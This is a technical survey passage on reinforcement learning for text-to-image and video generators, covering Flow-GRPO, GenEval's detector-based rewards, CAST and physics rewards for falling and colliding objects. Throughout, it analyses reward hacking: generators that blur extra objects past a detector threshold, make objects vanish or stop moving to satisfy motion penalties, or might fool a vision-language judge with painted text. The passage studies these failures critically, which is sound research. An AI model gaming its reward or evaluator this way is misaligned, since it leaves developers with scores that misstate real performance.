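Suppose a generator makes eight pictures for the prompt "a photo of four dogs". Three show the right number of dogs and earn a reward of 1, and the other five earn 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct picture gets an advantage of $(1-0.375)/0.484=+1.29$ and each wrong one gets $-0.375/0.484=-0.77$. If only one picture were correct, its advantage would be +2.65 and the others' would be −0.38, so a correct picture influences training more when correct pictures are rare. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

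Partial credit, like that given by the evaluator for coloured shapes, helps when every picture is wrong, and it also changes the advantages in a mixed group. Suppose three of the pictures have four dogs and earn 1, three have three dogs and earn 0.75, and two have only two dogs and earn 0.5. The advantages are now +1.12, −0.16 and −1.44, so the pictures with three dogs are barely penalized.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought this method to flow matching models. A flow matching model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise to a picture, so each step has only one possible outcome and training has no probability to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed path with a random one that, in theory, produces the same distribution of noisy pictures at every noise level.

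Let $t$ run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean picture), and let $v$ be the direction that the network predicts, which is the noise minus the clean picture. The ordinary sampler computes $x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-v\,\Delta t$. The random version is:

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-\left[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\right]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;z,\qquad \hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\,v$$

Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the picture, because substituting $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ and $v=\epsilon-x_0$ cancels everything except $\epsilon$. The extra term therefore removes just enough additional old noise to make room for the new. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean, so the clipped objective applies as before.

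At each step, the trained generator and the reference model draw from Gaussians of the same width, so the KL divergence used as a penalty is simply the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_t^2\Delta t$.

The two samplers match exactly only when the steps are infinitely small. Liu and colleagues still used just 10 steps in training and 40 in testing. Using fewer steps saves a lot of computation. It makes the training pictures rougher, but GRPO only has to rank them within a group.

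### A detector that counts

The counting reward comes from *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark of 553 short prompts that measures whether text-to-image models draw what the user asks for. The prompts are of six types: one object, two different objects, two to four of the same object, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given arrangement, and two objects in two different colours.

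The evaluator works as follows:

1. Mask2Former, a network that finds objects and traces their outlines, lists everything it recognises in the picture with a confidence for each. It knows 80 kinds of everyday object.
2. The program keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3. For counting prompts it raises the threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to report too many faint duplicates when several objects of one kind are present.
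3. For a count, the program compares the number of remaining detections with the number in the prompt.
4. For an arrangement, it compares the centres of the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart.
5. For a colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and passes the result to CLIP, which picks the best match from a list of colours.

A picture passes only if every element is right. To test the evaluator, Ghosh and colleagues collected five human judgements on each of 1,200 pictures. The evaluator agreed with people 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 pictures that all five people judged alike, the evaluator agreed with them 91% of the time. An older score, which uses CLIP to compare the whole picture with the whole prompt, was 22 points worse on counting.

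The detector can merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one detection. A hole in an object, such as the gap in a chair's back, can cause errors in the colour check. The detector is also less accurate on clip art and other simple drawings because it was trained on photographs.

This evaluator could not have rewarded the captioned turtles, because its 80 categories include neither turtles nor writing. But its confidence threshold of 0.9 can be exploited in another way. If the detector gives four dogs a confidence of 0.95 and a fifth, half hidden behind the others, only 0.85, the evaluator counts four dogs. This is a sensible compromise on ordinary pictures, but a generator trained on the score could learn to blur extra dogs so that they aren't counted.

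For training, Liu and colleagues changed the pass-or-fail score to one with partial credit. The reward for a count is:

$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{picture}}-N_{\text{prompt}}|}{N_{\text{prompt}}}$$

When the prompt asks for four dogs, a picture with three or five gets a reward of 0.75. For prompts about colour or position, the generator receives part of the reward if the right objects are present and the rest if their colour or position is also right. The researchers generated new prompts from GenEval's templates and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that differed only in the order of objects. They used more prompts of the types the original model handled worst.

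### A reader that checks spelling

The second reward concerns written words. Each prompt describes a scene with some text in quotation marks, such as a sign or a label. Optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the text in the generated picture, and the program computes the edit distance $N_e$, the smallest number of letters to insert, delete or replace to turn what it read into the requested text. With $N_{\text{ref}}$ characters requested, the reward is:

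$$r=\max\left(1-\frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\,0\right)$$

If the prompt asks for COFFEE and the sign reads COFEE, the sign needs one edit and the reward is $1-1/6=0.83$. A sign with no writing needs six edits, so its reward is 0. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy this way, so 92% accuracy means that about 92% of the characters were right on average. The share of signs without any mistake could be much lower.

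Reading is easier for a perception model than counting, because designers of fonts and signs try to make letters distinct, while objects such as dogs can overlap. A reward for correct text still covers very little of the picture. It does not depend on whether the sign hangs on anything or whether the street behind it looks like a street.

### What the rewards achieved

Liu and colleagues trained the openly available model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 24 pictures per group. The table shows the share of test pictures that passed GenEval's checks.

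| Prompt type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 98% | 100% |
| Two objects | 78% | 99% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Colour | 81% | 92% |
| Position | 24% | 99% |
| Two objects, two colours | 52% | 86% |
| Overall | 63% | 95% |

By the detector's reckoning, the violation rate fell from 37% to 5%. Accuracy on written text rose from 59% to 92%.

The same detector provided both the reward and the test, so these figures alone can't show whether the model counts better or just makes pictures that suit the detector. Two further tests help answer this. On a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the model's score for object counts rose from 0.59 to 0.68 and its score for spatial relations from 0.29 to 0.54. These gains are smaller than those on GenEval, though the two benchmarks use different prompts and scales. Liu and colleagues also asked for more objects than the two to four used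 in training. Accuracy rose from 13% to 48% for five or six objects, and from 2% to 12% for twelve. The improvement on larger numbers suggests that the model learned more than tricks for small ones, but 12% is too low to suggest that it learned to count in general.

The remaining 5% of failures are also unreliable. GenEval's evaluator disagreed with people 9% of the time even on pictures where they were unanimous. That rate may be lower today, because it was measured on pictures from 2023 generators, which were often hard to make out. But when a generator scores 95%, the evaluator's mistakes may still account for as much of the gap as the generator's.

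Liu and colleagues ran the training with and without the KL penalty and measured general picture quality on a separate set of prompts. Three trained networks scored the pictures. One rates aesthetics, DeQA rates technical faults such as blur on a scale up to 5, and ImageReward predicts human preference.

| Training | Task score | Aesthetics | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% (GenEval), 59% (text) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
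| GenEval reward, no penalty | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval reward, with penalty | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text reward, no penalty | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text reward, with penalty | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

The penalty kept picture quality close to the original model's and hardly changed the task scores, although training took longer to reach them. Without it, the pictures looked much worse, especially with the GenEval reward. When a prompt asks for four dogs, that reward gives the same score to every picture with four detectable dogs, however ugly, so only the penalty favours the better-looking ones.

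Diversity suffered with another reward, PickScore, a network that predicts which of two pictures people would prefer. When Liu and colleagues trained on it without the penalty, different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented this too. A generator can keep moving towards the pictures with the highest preference score, whereas any arrangement of four dogs satisfies a count, which may be why the two kinds of reward went wrong in different ways.

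Liu and colleagues conclude that very little reward hacking occurred. The evidence supports this for quality and diversity, as long as the penalty is in place. It is weaker for counts, because nobody checked by eye how often the trained generator's images passed with the wrong count.

### Training without the random path

Flow-GRPO became the standard starting point for later work, including work on videos of puzzles, but it is slow because it has to sample with random steps and learn from every one. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested which components of such methods matter. They varied the policy-gradient formula, the way of estimating a picture's probability, and the sampler, all on the same Stable Diffusion model.

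The other way to estimate the probability uses only the finished picture. The program adds fresh noise to the picture, as in ordinary training, and measures the network's error in predicting the direction $v$. Because diffusion losses are weighted likelihood bounds, a small error indicates that the picture is probable under the generator. This estimate doesn't depend on the steps that produced the picture, so the sampler can be the ordinary deterministic one. The pictures in a group then differ only because they start from different noise.

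With this estimate and the deterministic sampler, the choice of formula made little difference. GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.94, and three simpler formulas without clipping reached 0.96. The best combination reached 0.95 in less than 90 GPU-hours, 4.6 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. It also scored 0.94 on written text, compared with 0.92 for Flow-GRPO.

Choi, Zhu and colleagues call the probability estimate the dominant factor, though by their own figures much of the reduction in computing time comes from the sampler. Changing the estimate while keeping the random sampler made training only 1.24 times as fast, because the random sampler needs about 40 steps for a usable picture and the deterministic one needs 10. The new estimate matters chiefly because it makes it possible to use the deterministic sampler.

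Their headline gain, from 0.24 to 0.95, also needs correcting, because 0.24 is the original model's score without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Almost everyone uses that model with guidance, which raises its score to 0.63. As a side benefit, the trained generator no longer needs guidance, so each picture takes half the computation.

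General quality held up on most of the learned scores. After training on the GenEval reward, the model's ImageReward score was 1.26, compared with 0.85 for the original model with guidance, and its aesthetics score was almost the same (5.33, compared with 5.36). Choi, Zhu and colleagues did not measure diversity and list it as something for later work to test.

A second study from the same group goes a step further. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, no longer estimate probabilities at all. They take the flow matching loss on each generated picture and weight it by the reward:

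$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\lVert v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2+\beta(r)\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{anchor}}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $r$ is positive for pictures that did well and negative for those that did badly. The first term pulls the network's prediction $v_\theta$ towards the good pictures and pushes it away from the bad ones. The second term keeps the prediction near an anchor, such as the reference model, with a strength $\beta$ that may depend on the reward. Without the anchor, moving the prediction away from a bad picture would lower the loss indefinitely. Several recent methods with different justifications are special cases of this formula.

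The result looks a lot like the weighted denoising loss that DDPO beat in 2023. Those early weights were never negative, so training could imitate good pictures but could not learn directly from bad ones. The early version also collected 10,000 pictures per round instead of 256. Black and colleagues tried more frequent rounds, which helped up to a point, but the method still did worse than DDPO. The lack of negative weights is therefore a plausible reason for its weaker results.

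### A separate reward for each requirement

By 2026, several methods had reached about 0.95 on GenEval, which left little room to compare them. In late 2025, Kamath and colleagues released GenEval 2, a harder successor with 800 prompts. One describes five striped monkeys, three pink cows and four clocks in a specified arrangement. Each prompt contains three to ten requirements covering objects, counts, attributes, actions and positions. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, answers one question for each requirement, and the score is the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

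Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, used this scoring to train two strong open models, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512. They first tested whether a general preference score would work instead. PickScore's values barely varied across 307,772 pictures from four models. For pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, PickScore and GenEval 2 agreed on the better one only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The low agreement matters more than the narrow range of scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so a narrow range does no harm in itself if the small differences are meaningful, but PickScore's differences are apparently a very poor guide to whether counts and positions are correct.

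Adding up the GenEval 2 answers gives a better reward but hides which answers were right. If one picture has the right number of cows but the wrong number of clocks, and another has the reverse, their totals are the same, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. It then reinforces or discourages each picture as a whole, including its correct and incorrect counts.

CAST keeps the requirements apart in three steps. For a group of 16 pictures, it first computes a separate advantage for each requirement, using the same formula as GRPO. It then estimates where in the picture each requirement is decided. To do this, it runs the vision-language model with the prompt as the answer it has to produce, and records which parts of the picture the model attends to at the words "three pink cows". This yields a heatmap $w_k$ for requirement $k$. Finally, it combines the two into an advantage for each small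 patch $p$ of the picture:

$$M_p=\sum_{k} A_k\,w_{k,p}$$

The program limits $M_p$ to between −5 and 5. In the first picture above, patches around the cows now receive a positive advantage, and patches around the clocks receive a negative one. Each patch has its own probability ratio in the clipped objective, so the update can reinforce the cows while discouraging the clocks.

Yu and Lu also limited the random steps to the part of sampling where they are useful. They tracked how well the unfinished picture matched the prompt and found that the layout was mostly settled after 14% of the steps in Qwen-Image and 21% in FLUX.2. CAST adds randomness in two consecutive steps within that early period and keeps the other steps deterministic, as in ordinary sampling.

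One experiment compared CAST with Flow-GRPO trained on the average of the same GenEval 2 answers. Both methods generated 2,048 pictures and made 128 updates during training.

| Model and training | Overall | Counts | Positions | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, untrained | 83.2 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 52.7 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 53.4 |
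| Qwen-Image-2512, untrained | 78.0 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 50.7 |
| Flow-GRPO | 79.6 | 70.5 | 58.6 | 50.7 |
| CAST | 80.8 | 72.4 | 60.5 | 51.3 |

CAST's overall gain was about twice that of Flow-GRPO on FLUX.2 and 1.8 times on Qwen-Image. On 50 difficult prompts that the researchers selected before training, it was 1.93 times as large on FLUX.2 and 3.07 times on Qwen-Image. The ratios for these 50 prompts are imprecise because the untrained models' scores on them varied by almost two points between sets of random seeds. Scores on the full set varied much less, but that spread was measured only by sampling repeatedly from one trained model. Repeating the training might shift the results by more.

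CAST's gains are small compared with Flow-GRPO's rise from 63% to 95%, but the comparison is unfair because CAST started from much stronger models and took about 33 GPU-hours per model. Choi, Zhu and colleagues estimate that Flow-GRPO's result took around 400 GPU-hours for a smaller model, though on a different type of GPU.

Another experiment on FLUX.2 tested whether the heatmaps work as Yu and Lu intended. Using separate advantages without heatmaps gave an overall score of 85.1. Shuffling the heatmaps, so that the advantage for the cows might be applied to the clocks, gave 85.0. Matching them correctly gave 86.0. The improvement evidently comes from applying each advantage to the correct region, since weighting regions differently did not help by itself.

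They also tried supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, they generated 64 pictures and trained on the three with the highest scores, using the ordinary loss. On FLUX.2, this took 65,536 pictures and about 750 GPU-hours, and reached 83.9, less than Flow-GRPO reached with one thirty-second as many pictures.

Qwen3-VL supplied the reward and also scored the test, so CAST's results are open to the same doubt as Flow-GRPO's counts. The pictures didn't get worse on the benchmark for general quality, but that benchmark can't confirm that a picture contains four clocks. Qwen3-VL can read text in pictures, so a painted number could in principle mislead it, as one misled LLaVA. A second judge would be a simple safeguard. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), another study of self-improving image generators, has a different and larger vision-language model answer the same GenEval 2 questions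 and reports its scores beside the official ones. If training has taught a generator only to score well with one judge, the two scores should diverge, unless both judges make the same mistakes.

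## Falling and thrown objects in generated video

A rule about motion applies to a series of frames, so it can't be checked in a single picture the way a detector can count dogs. A dropped ball can look right in every frame and still fall too slowly. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) tested perhaps the simplest such rule. They gave video generators a picture of an object hanging in mid-air and measured how closely the generated videos matched a real fall.

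### The drop test

About 15 volunteers hung household objects from thin wires, let them go and filmed the falls with phones on tripods. They made 361 clips, each starting at the moment of release, and the researchers added 60 simulated ones. In every clip, the object starts at rest, the camera stays still and only gravity acts on the object until it hits something, so the first frame largely determines what should happen next.

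For scoring, a network called SAM 2 traces the object's outline through each video. Trajectory error is the average distance between the object's centre in the generated video and in the real one, as a fraction of the picture's height. Shape overlap divides the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

Eight generators of the time, including OpenAI's Sora, Kling and Runway Gen-3, had trajectory errors between 0.138 and 0.187 on the real clips. In a random selection of their videos, most objects didn't move. Others rose, changed shape or fell at a slant, and sometimes a new object appeared.

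Li and colleagues then fine-tuned one of these models, the openly available Open-Sora, on 5,000 simulated clips with its ordinary flow matching loss. Each clip lasted two seconds and showed one to six objects falling from a height of 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The trajectory error on real clips fell from 0.175 to 0.076, well below that of every other model in the test. Increasing the number of clips to as many as 20,000 brought no further gain. The same model with a randomly initialised denoising network did much worse, so the earlier training on ordinary video mattered too. A distribution-matching loss could evidently teach a generator to make objects fall more realistically when all the fine-tuning clips showed falling objects.

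The generator had not learned a general law, however. For heights and distances outside the training range, the average error in the time of impact rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds, which is large given that a fall from one metre takes 0.45 seconds. The researchers also tested pictures that did not determine how long the fall should last, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one farther away and higher up. After training on such scenes, the generator produced falls that were each physically possible, but when the researchers generated 128 videos from each of 50 pictures, the spread of drop times was wrong for all 50.

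Newer models still generate falling objects inaccurately. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) tested eight models, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, on five simulated tasks such as bounces and collisions. Every model's three-dimensional trajectory error was largest on free fall, even though only one object moves, because an early mistake affects all the later positions. Averaged over the five tasks, even the best model's error was about twice the distance the objects should have travelled, though part of that error may come from estimating depth in the generated video. The models whose frames looked most like the reference frames tended to have the worst trajectories, with a correlation of 0.89 across the eight models. Fine-tuning Wan 2.2, an open model, on 5,000 simulated clips reduced its trajectory error by about a fifth, with the largest improvement on free fall.

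Jain and Wu also looked for physical quantities inside Wan 2.2. A linear readout of the network's internal values could recover an object's current position, but its velocity only weakly. That may be one reason a model can place an object convincingly in each frame and still move it at the wrong speed.

### Following a gradient through the perception model

After fine-tuning Open-Sora, Li and colleagues trained it further with three rewards, each in a separate run. All three compare the generated video with a simulated video of the same drop. The segmentation reward is the overlap between the object's outlines in the two videos, as identified by SAM 2. The flow reward penalises differences in optical flow, which is how far and in what direction the content at each pixel moves between two frames. A network called RAFT estimates this flow. The depth reward penalises differences in estimated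 distance from the camera.

| Training | Trajectory error, real clips | Shape overlap, real clips | Shape overlap, unseen simulated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Open-Sora | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.034 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.129 |
| Then segmentation reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.145 |
| Then flow reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.071 |
| Then depth reward | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.096 |

Fine-tuning accounted for more than 90% of the total reduction in trajectory error. Each reward mostly improved the property it measured. The flow reward improved motion but nearly halved the shape overlap on unseen simulated objects, and the depth reward reduced that overlap by a quarter. Even with reward training, objects sometimes blurred or disappeared after a collision.

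Policy-gradient methods use the reward as a plain number, but Li and colleagues used its derivative, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the reward. Let $x_0'$ be the generated video, $m$ the perception model's output (such as the outlines) and $\theta$ the generator's weights. By the chain rule:

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial m}\;\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_0'}\;\frac{dx_0'}{d\theta}$$

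One training step runs as follows:

1. The generator produces a video from noise, and the perception model processes it.
2. The program compares the perception model's output with the reference and calculates the reward and its derivative with respect to that output.
3. It carries the derivative backwards through the perception model, whose weights stay frozen, to obtain a desired change for each pixel.
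4. It carries this on through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Since every step uses the same weights, their contributions add up:

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\sum_t\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t}\;\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised video at step $t$, and $\partial x_t/\partial\theta$ is the direct effect of the weights on that step.

This only works if every operation has a useful derivative. SAM 2 normally gives each pixel a raw score and then rounds it to "object" or "background". Rounding, like the connected-component check, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so Li and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The sigmoid turns a raw score of 0.5 into 0.62 and a score of 0.6 into 0.65, whereas rounding would turn both into 1.

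The derivative gives a direction of change for every pixel from a single video, whereas a policy gradient requires comparing many videos to find out what helped. Computing the derivative takes more memory, because the program needs the intermediate results of the whole calculation. According to a survey by Ma and colleagues, VADER, the method that Li and colleagues adapted, reduces memory use in three ways. It follows the gradient through only some of the denoising steps, trains small additions to the weights instead of all the weights, and recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them. Li and colleagues followed the gradient through every step and could process only one video at a time.

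As with classifier guidance, the gradient also leads to any pixel changes that raise the reward by causing errors in the perception model. If the first frame allows falls of different lengths, a reward that compares each video with one simulated reference penalises every possible fall except the simulated one.

### Constant acceleration as a rule

A reward based on a rule about acceleration can score a generated video without a reference video. *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a reward in a method called NewtonRewards, which covers free fall, horizontal and upward throws, and objects sliding down or up a ramp. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) lists NewtonRewards first among methods that check generated videos against physical laws.

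In each of these motions, a constant force acts on the object, so its acceleration is constant. Its acceleration in the picture is also constant if the camera is fixed and views the scene from the side. An object at position $X$ and distance $Z$ from a camera with focal length $f$ appears at $x=fX/Z$, so if $Z$ is constant, the motion in the picture is a scaled copy of the real motion.

Let $v_t$ be the velocity at frame $t$, $a$ the acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between frames. Under constant acceleration:

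$$v_{t+1}-v_t=a\,\Delta t,\qquad v_t-v_{t-1}=a\,\Delta t$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the unknown acceleration:

$$v_{t+1}-2v_t+v_{t-1}=0$$

The velocity is not directly available, but RAFT can estimate the optical flow $\phi_t$, the movement per frame, which is roughly $v_t\,\Delta t$. Putting the flow in place of the velocity gives the residual that training tries to reduce:

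$$R_{\text{kinematic}}=\lVert\phi_{t+1}-2\phi_t+\phi_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

The expression inside the bars is the second difference of the flow. The invented examples below apply it to the object's speed in four consecutive frames.

| Object | Speeds | Second differences |
|---|---|---|
| Falls correctly | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and 4 − 6 + 2 = 0 |
| Hovers in mid-air | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Has vanished, leaving a still background | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 and 0 |
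| Drifts at a steady speed | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Falls jerkily | 1, 2, 4, 4 | 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 and 4 − 8 + 2 = −2 |

The residual penalises the jerky fall but gives the first four objects the same perfect score. Subtracting out the unknown acceleration also removed gravity, so the residual does not penalise an object that falls at half the correct acceleration, or upwards, either. The evaluator is therefore misspecified even when the optical flow is perfect.

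Correct videos may score worse than empty ones. Le and colleagues compute the residual over the whole frame, since nothing moves except the object. As written, their formula compares the flow at the same pixel in successive frames instead of following the object. If a small object crosses a pixel in a single frame at speed 3, the flows there are 0, 3 and 0, which give a second difference of −6 even if the fall is perfect. Landings also add to the residual, because speeds of 3, 4 and 0 give −5. The clips last two seconds, long enough to include a landing, since an object dropped from 1.5 metres hits the ground after 0.55 seconds.

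### Training on the residual alone

Le and colleagues simulated 50,000 training videos and fine-tuned Open-Sora on them with its ordinary loss, so it could continue a video from its first four frames. They then compared several rewards, including the three from *PISA Experiments*. Like those rewards, the residual is differentiable, so training can follow its gradient through RAFT. The full method adds a second term, which they call the mass conservation reward. The last column averages the relative improvements on the four measures shown and one further measure of shape.

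| Reward after fine-tuning | Trajectory error | Shape overlap | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 | – |
| PISA flow | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.280 | 2.72 | 7.61% |
| PISA depth | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.288 | 3.47 | 0.37% |
| PISA segmentation | 0.110 | 0.114 | 0.280 | 3.29 | 0.65% |
| Residual only | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 2.53 | 8.10% |
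| "Mass" only | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.279 | 3.33 | 0.25% |
| Residual and "mass" | 0.096 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 3.04 | 9.75% |

Training on the residual alone made objects disappear. Le and colleagues show an example and report that the average speed in the generated videos fell by two thirds, from 0.102 to 0.034. They call this reward hacking. Yet this run ranked second overall in the table and had the lowest acceleration error, so someone who looked only at the overall average might have accepted it.

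More than half of that 8.10% comes from the acceleration error. The other measures improve by an average of 4.2% with the residual alone and 10.1% with the full method, a much clearer difference. The acceleration error probably favours videos with little motion, because it magnifies small wobbles and an object that barely moves is likely to wobble less. The program calculates acceleration by dividing a difference in positions by the square of the time between frames. At 16 frames per second, this multiplies the difference by 256, so a wobble of 1% of the picture's size becomes an acceleration of 2.56.

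Frozen motion only partly explains the result. The vertical residual fell from 0.00114 to 0.00033, but the horizontal residual almost doubled, from 0.00051 to 0.00099. The full method reached a lower total than training on the residual alone, so making objects vanish did not minimize the penalty. Either training lowered one part of the penalty in an easy way and then got stuck, or an object that fades partway through a video creates new changes in flow as it disappears.

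In simulated tests with higher falls, faster throws and steeper ramps than in training, the full method still improved the average by 8.6%. It helped much less on PISA's 361 real clips, where the trajectory error fell only from 0.1716 to 0.1698. The starting error was surprisingly close to the 0.175 that Li and colleagues measured for Open-Sora before any fine-tuning. They then reached 0.076 with a tenth as many simulated videos. The two models received different inputs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the physics learned in simulation evidently transferred poorly to the real clips.

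### Whether the "mass" reward measures mass

The second term uses V-JEPA 2, a network that turns video frames into lists of numbers, or features, that describe their content. For each of the $T$ frames, the program compares the features $z_t$ of the generated video with those of a simulated video of the same motion:

$$R_{\text{mass}}=\frac1T\sum_t\lVert z_t^{\text{gen}}-z_t^{\text{sim}}\rVert^2$$

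Le and colleagues argue that an object's appearance gives clues to its material and therefore its mass, and that mass affects how the object responds to a force. The first claim holds only loosely, since a hollow ball can look exactly like a solid one. The second is true in general but irrelevant to their five motions. Gravity pulls on an object in proportion to its mass, so mass cancels out and everything in free fall has the acceleration $g$. Mass also cancels on a ramp, where an object sliding down at an angle $\theta$ with friction coefficient $\mu$ has the acceleration $g(\sin\theta-\mu\cos\theta)$. A reward that measured mass perfectly would not help predict any of these motions.

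The term measures how closely a generated video resembles a reference video, much as the PISA rewards do. It penalizes vanishing because the object is still there in the simulated frames. Every training example therefore needs a simulated counterpart, so NewtonRewards is not purely rule-based.

On its own, the "mass" term barely changed the velocity and acceleration errors. *PAVXploreRL* (2026), which trains video models for robots, reports that a reward for similar V-JEPA features tends to favour static predictions of high visual quality. A still object in roughly the right place may look similar enough to score well. Such a preference could partly explain why the average speed under the full method, 0.071, was 30% lower than after fine-tuning. But Le and colleagues do not give the average speed of the simulated videos, so the full method may instead have corrected objects that had moved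 too fast.

### Collisions

When two balls collide, their acceleration should change abruptly, so a constant-acceleration reward would punish a correct video. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PhysRVG*, went back to reference videos to cover collisions, pendulums, rolling and free fall. Their generator, based on Wan 2.2, continues a real video from its first five frames. SAM 2 finds the objects in the generated and the real continuation, and the reward is the negative of the average distance between their centres:

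$$R=-\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\sum_{t}w_t\,\lVert p_{t,s}^{\text{real}}-p_{t,s}^{\text{gen}}\rVert$$

Here $p_{t,s}$ is the position of object $s$ at frame $t$, $N$ is the number of objects, $T$ is the number of frames, and $w_t$ is a weight. They trained with GRPO, so they did not need a derivative of SAM 2's output.

Zhang and colleagues observed reward hacking when they weighted all frames equally, as the generator favoured simple straight-line motion and avoided collisions. A ball that keeps rolling straight is in the right place until impact, and an incorrect rebound may lower the reward more than no rebound. The researchers therefore looked for sudden jumps in acceleration, which indicate a collision, and gave those frames a weight of 3 and neighbouring frames a weight of 2.

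| Training | Average distance (pixels) | Shape overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original Wan 2.2 | 162.8 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuned | 46.3 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuned, then reward | 17.3 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned, then reward with extra help on hard clips | 15.0 | 0.64 |

The first step looks bigger than it is because the original model received only a single image, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The reward then cut the remaining error by almost two thirds, compared with 12% at best in *PISA Experiments*. Five frames determine the rest of the motion much better than one, so the reward is less likely to penalise a correct alternative. The test set contained only about 50 videos, and the test measured error with the same distance as the reward. But the model also scored 0.44 on VideoPhy-2, a separate benchmark of physical realism, compared with 0.21 for the original version.

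The collision weights made little difference to the average distance, which was 15.0 pixels with them and 15.4 without. Raising the weight for collision frames from 3 to 5 increased it to 16.2. The main evidence for the weights is example videos in which the generator handled impacts correctly only after training with them.

The "extra help" in the last row of the table addresses a weakness of comparing samples with one another. On difficult clips, every sample was poor, and Zhang and colleagues saw results on those clips get worse while results on easy clips improved. When the average distance for a group exceeded 8 pixels, they added the ordinary flow matching loss on the real video. With a threshold of 4 pixels, too much of the training went to imitating real video, and the final distance was 22.4 pixels.

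Some objects still changed colour after a collision, and an extra ball appeared in one video. Zhang and colleagues point out that their reward depends only on the trajectory of the annotated objects, so neither fault lowers the reward.

### Newer rewards and slower motion

Human movement is harder to score than a rolling ball because a body has many joints and constantly pushes against the ground. *PhyMotion* (2026) describes a reward that reconstructs a three-dimensional body from the generated video and places it in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The program checks whether joints bend or turn too fast, whether feet slide or float, and whether the movement would need implausible forces. In 1,200 comparisons of two videos, this score matched human judgements about 80% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for most existing scores.

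Training on the reward raised a small generator's Elo rating, a score based on pairwise human preferences, by 68 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. However, a standard measure of movement in the videos fell by 35% for this generator and by 55% for another. Judges found 8% of the videos too slow, up from 3%, although the share that completed the requested action also rose, from 13.9% to 21.5%. The researchers attribute isolated cases of suppressed motion to reward hacking. The reward favors stillness because joint speeds, forces and foot sliding all decrease when a person hardly moves.

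Rewards for general video quality can reduce movement much more. In their work on velocity matching, Choi and colleagues trained a video generator on learned scores for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. A similar measure of movement fell from 54.17 to 2.78, even though the reward included motion quality. Replacing the visual-quality score with a human-preference score raised the overall benchmark result from 71.04 to 80.39 but left movement at only 5.56. The researchers then added a reward for optical flow to encourage movement directly.

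*MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot videos, addresses the same problem. Its physics test tracks an object with SAM 2 and fits a smooth curve to its path, so an object that a robot holds still could get a high score. To prevent this, a vision-language model first checks for visible motion, and a video without any can receive at most 5 points out of 100.

*Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest method, CoDance, which trains two parts of a video model together. One part reasons about the physics and rewrites the prompt, and the other generates the video. CoDance rewards both for matching the real continuation of a scene, based on where and when things move, pixel differences, and the changing distances between tracked points. In one example, objects on a rotating platform stayed almost motionless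 when only the generator was trained, but turned with the platform after joint training.

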